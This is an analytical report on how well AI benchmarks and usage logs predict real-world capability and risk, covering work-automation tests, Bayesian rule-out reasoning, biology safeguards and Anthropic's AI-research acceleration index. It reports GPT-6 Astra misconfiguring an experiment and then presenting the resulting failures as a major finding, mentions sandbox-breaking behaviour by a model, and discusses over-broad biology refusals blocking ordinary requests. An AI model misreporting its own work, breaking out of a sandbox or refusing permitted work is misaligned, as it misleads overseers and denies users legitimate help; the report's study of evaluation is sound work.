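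But usage logs show demand and habits, not the limit of what a model can do. If people don't ask a model to check a contract, the reason may be that it would do the job badly, that their employer forbids it or that they have never thought of it. The logs look the same in all three cases. They also seldom record whether the advice worked. According to the climate study, people who agree to share their chats may not be typical.

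Logs are an especially poor guide to rare misuse. If one conversation in 200,000 involved a dangerous request, a sample of 500,000 would contain only two or three, and the most careful misusers might avoid any service that keeps records. A benchmark can test the relevant knowledge even if nobody has asked about it, but it doesn't measure how many people want that knowledge. Testers need both sources, because logs show common uses that benchmarks omit and benchmarks can detect abilities that few people have tried to use.

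### How good the newest models are at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results by Epoch AI's standards for employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task, but at 65% a manager would reject the work or send it back.

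The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work.

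Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. The tasks came from one organisation and were marked by its own standards, and research planning is harder to delegate than much office work.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, which are a broader sample of work. It measures how often human evaluators judge a model's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index launched, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score is still low, but it has risen about sixfold. Part of the rise may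 come from better supporting software, which the testers upgraded at the same time.

### When scores predict use

A test can set tasks similar to those in real use and still predict the results poorly. The simulated patients faced the same scenarios and questions as the real participants, but their results were a poor guide because they behaved differently from real people. The Oxford trial is the clearest evidence of the user's effect on results, since it kept the task the same and changed only who did it. The comparisons in cybersecurity and office work differ in several ways at once, so it is harder to say why a score failed to predict the result.

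The Oxford figures also suggest that a better model might help little if its users behaved the same way. If a new model named a relevant condition every time when tested alone, instead of 94.9% of the time, an exam could detect the improvement. But if the two later losses stayed proportionally the same, users' success would rise from 34.5% to only about 36%. If users instead adopted every relevant suggestion that the old models made, their success would roughly double, to 69%, and an exam could not detect the change.

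When a model works alone, its score depends heavily on how testers check success. On AA-Briefcase, the set of long office projects in the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model in June 2026. But The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Even a model that met each of a task's 20 independent criteria 84% of the time would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. The share of criteria met is a reasonable guide for someone who will correct the draft, but the share of tasks with every criterion met is better for someone who wants to send it straight to a client.

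The number of attempts a benchmark allows matters for the same reason. Some security benchmarks in Epoch AI's review score a single attempt, while others count a success if any of several attempts works. The second method can be more realistic for misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. Single-attempt scoring is closer to medical use when a patient acts on the first advice given.

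Scores predicted the order of models better than the quality of their work. When Epoch AI tested models on its staff's tasks in October, the two best were also the two that had led its capabilities index in September. Their work still needed correcting, which a manager could not have predicted from the index.

Even the ranking of models becomes unreliable when they are close in ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a software company that chose by the general index would have picked the model that scored lower in its own field. The two models tied on Epoch AI's tasks.

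User opinion can also differ from test scores. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the capabilities index, but the blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback on it has been negative. Users found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what they wanted. The comments he collected are not a representative survey, and people can prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. But static benchmarks barely test whether a model can work out what users want, because their questions state exactly what it has to do.

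## Which decisions a test score can support

Testers can use a low score in a sensitive domain as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which they call a rule-out. For example, a model that can't answer written questions about why an experiment failed probably won't be much help to a novice trying to fix one. Treating a high score as proof of danger, called a rule-in, requires much stronger assumptions. A high score doesn't reliably predict what people will achieve with a model, because misuse also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written exam covers none of these.

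### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerously capable. Suppose also that dangerous models score high on a certain test 90% of the time. Other models score high 50% of the time, because a model can pass an exam without being much use in a laboratory. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real test.

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are capable and 270 of those score high. So do 350 of the 700 incapable ones. That makes 620 high scorers, of which 270, or about 44%, are capable. Among the 380 low scorers only 30 are capable, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

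P(capable | low score) = P(low score | capable) × P(capable) / P(low score) = 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.38 ≈ 0.08.

A high score raises the probability that a model is capable from 30% to 44%, and a low score cuts it to 8%. But using a low score to rule out capability depends on good elicitation. If weak prompting makes capable models score low 40% of the time, 120 of the 470 low scorers are capable, and a low score leaves the probability at about 26%.

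| Test | Capable models score high | Incapable models score high | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well elicited | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Weakly elicited | 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| Nearly saturated | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |

Only 38 models in 1,000 get a low score on the nearly saturated test, but that score is as informative as a low score on the well-elicited test. The nearly saturated test can therefore still be used to clear a weak model, but hardly ever a leading one.

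Whether 8% is low enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If clearing a dangerous model is *L* times as costly as restricting a harmless one, restriction has the lower expected cost when

P(capable) > 1 / (1 + L).

With *L* = 10, the line is at 9%. The probability is already above that before the test and stays above it after a high score, so only a low score on a well-elicited test would change the decision. With *L* = 100, the line is at 1%, and even that low score would not bring the probability below it. A second low score, on another test of the same quality, would lower the probability only to 1.7% even if the two tests' errors were independent, and tests run with the same weak prompts tend to be wrong in the same cases.

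SecureBio considers a false all-clear far worse than a false alarm in biology, which corresponds to a large *L*. Vaccaro and colleagues draw the same conclusion for uplift studies. They want these studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. They also want researchers to set a limit in advance and show that the effect lies below it, rather than call a model safe because a study found "no significant difference". The laboratory trial estimated a ratio between 0.74 and 2.62 for a typical task, which would pass with a limit of 5 and fail with a limit of 2.

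### Tests among other kinds of evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Expert interviews, forecasts, lessons from past attacks | Rarely convinces sceptics |
| Tests | Written exams, agentic tasks | Uncertain link to real harm |
| Uplift studies | A trial with novices in a laboratory | Slow, expensive and easy to design badly |
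| Incidents and near misses | An attack in which AI helped | Arrives too late to prevent the harm |

SecureBio compares tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which come between theory and clinical trials. This ranking of evidence is only approximate, because quality varies within each tier. SecureBio says a weekend trial with ten friends in a rented laboratory would be hardly better than anecdote, so a careful agentic test could well be stronger evidence.

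Even an incident might not show whether AI made the difference. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have caused one without AI, and investigators would struggle to prove that they needed the model. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters and of the Aum Shinrikyo cult took years, even though AI was not involved.

Cheap tests can also help decide where to spend money on better evidence, because a high score can justify a closer look at a model even when it doesn't justify concluding that the model is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose benchmark scores predict uplift above a preset level.

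### The cost of false alarms

Caution has drawbacks too. A policy of restricting any model whose test score doesn't rule out danger will restrict every leading model once they all pass the test, whether or not anyone has shown that they cause harm.

Users of the most capable models already face such restrictions in biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026), Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions switched users to a weaker model. He estimated that about 5% of ordinary requests triggered a safeguard of any kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*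 (2026), biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, but this may be harder for a student or a small laboratory than for a large company.

Zvi accepts the trade-off because he thinks the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable was no Fable. People who disagree may accept the same test results but differ about *L*. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad should restrict a model only if it is more than 50% likely to be dangerous, and the high score in the example puts that likelihood at just 44%. Someone who considers a missed danger ten times worse should restrict it above 9%. Better tests would reduce the uncertainty about the model but would not resolve this difference in values.

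### How developers have used scores

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. Benchmarks with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published whether they ran any such tests. Ho and Berg considered low scores reassuring and high scores highly ambiguous, in line with the worked example.

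Many of the other tests were hard to interpret. In one written trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. Sceptics also objected that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. None of the tests fully addressed this objection, though people more worried about the risk reply that many people already have access to such a laboratory.

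Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk that the model could help amateurs make biological weapons. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could do this, yet they thought the decision largely justified. Both judgements make sense if the burden of proof is on the developer to rule out the danger.

Anthropic's recent system cards follow similar reasoning. They treat a VCT score as notable if it at least matches the experts' 22.1%. The September 2026 card reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. VCT still separates models from one another, but the leading ones score so far above 22.1% that the test can't rule any of them out as a risk. Anthropic can't say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, and applies safeguards as if it could.

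A higher threshold concerns new weapons. To cross it, a model would have to be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this decision and also relies on experts who work with the model. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold but still restricted dual-use biology research, which its own rules did not require given the test results.

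Some of Anthropic's human studies have clearer thresholds. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a study that asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a detailed virology protocol. Twelve who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. A result below 1.8 would have been notable. The groups were small and worked only on paper, but readers can see how far the model was from the threshold.

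Cybersecurity offers better grounds for a rule-in. Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench, so Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative enough. Anthropic restricted access to the model because the model had found unknown flaws in real software and in many cases turned them into working attacks. That is much stronger evidence than a high exam score, because the model carried out the dangerous task itself.

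### An index as a check for acceleration

Anthropic has also tried to use an index to rule out a capability. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Earlier system cards used a set of automated research tasks to show that models fell short of this threshold. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer show that a model was below it.

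The company therefore turned to its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compared their slopes:

slope ratio = later rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement.

A ratio near 1 would mean that progress had not sped up, and so that AI had not sped it up. A high ratio would be harder to interpret, because more staff or computing power could also produce it.

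The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three dates separated the two lines. Each line was based on a handful of models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

Without the rule-out, Anthropic gave other reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. It interviewed staff and attributed the gains to human research. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution proved overstated when examined. The ratio also reflects only the models that helped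 to build Mythos Preview, and nobody had yet seen Mythos Preview's own effect on later models. Anthropic considers the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the research is confidential.

The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. By November, Anthropic thought a lasting change of slope fitted the data better, according to passages from its Mythos 5.2 system card that Zvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The ratio was now 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Zvi objected that such figures can't rule out a doubling. He is right, but they don't establish one either.

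METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, put the ratio at 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

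The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The index had shown that progress was speeding up, but deciding why, and whether it would continue, took interviews, internal records and judgement.

### What official documents ask for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this group. They include benchmarks and evaluations of capability, as well as the model's size, training data, training compute and number of users. The annex names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can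 argue that it poses no systemic risk. A low score could support that argument but would not remove the presumption by itself.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, treats question sets as one of several testing methods, along with red-teaming and uplift studies. It also asks developers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could. Unless they do, a low score can't rule out a dangerous ability.

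The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published an initial public draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). In it, NIST advises evaluators to define what they want to find out first and then select a benchmark that serves that purpose. The comment period runs until March 31, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, to show how a more detailed statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely.

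These documents help more with running a test than with interpreting its result. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

### What a report must state

Zvi asks what higher score on Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests would have led the company to a different conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed in August 2025, would require developers to answer that question. The standard draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Several of its requirements concern whether a score can support a decision.

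| The report states | Why a decision depends on it |
|---|---|
| The threat that the test concerns, with an example item | Readers can judge how closely the items resemble the real task |
| The number and type of items, and how they were graded | These affect the score from guessing and the margin of error |
| The exact model version and the active safeguards | A low score may come from refusals |
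| The prompts, tools and other elicitation | A low score may come from a weak setup |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty | A small difference may be chance |
| Who the human experts were and how they worked | "Above expert level" means little without this |
| Which results would rule the capability in or out | Otherwise the developer can move the line after seeing the score |

Under the STREAM standard, developers should also report whether they registered their conditions in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed about the results. If some details are too hazardous to publish, an independent body can inspect them and vouch for them in the report. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement even if the test itself is poor.

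A reader needs the number of questions and the refusal rate, as well as the percentage, to judge whether a low score rules out expert-level performance. Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 18% on a virology test on which experts average 22.1%. If the test has 322 questions, the 95% interval around 18% extends to 22.2%, just above the expert average. If the model refused a fifth of the questions and refusals were counted as wrong, it scored 22.5% on those it answered.
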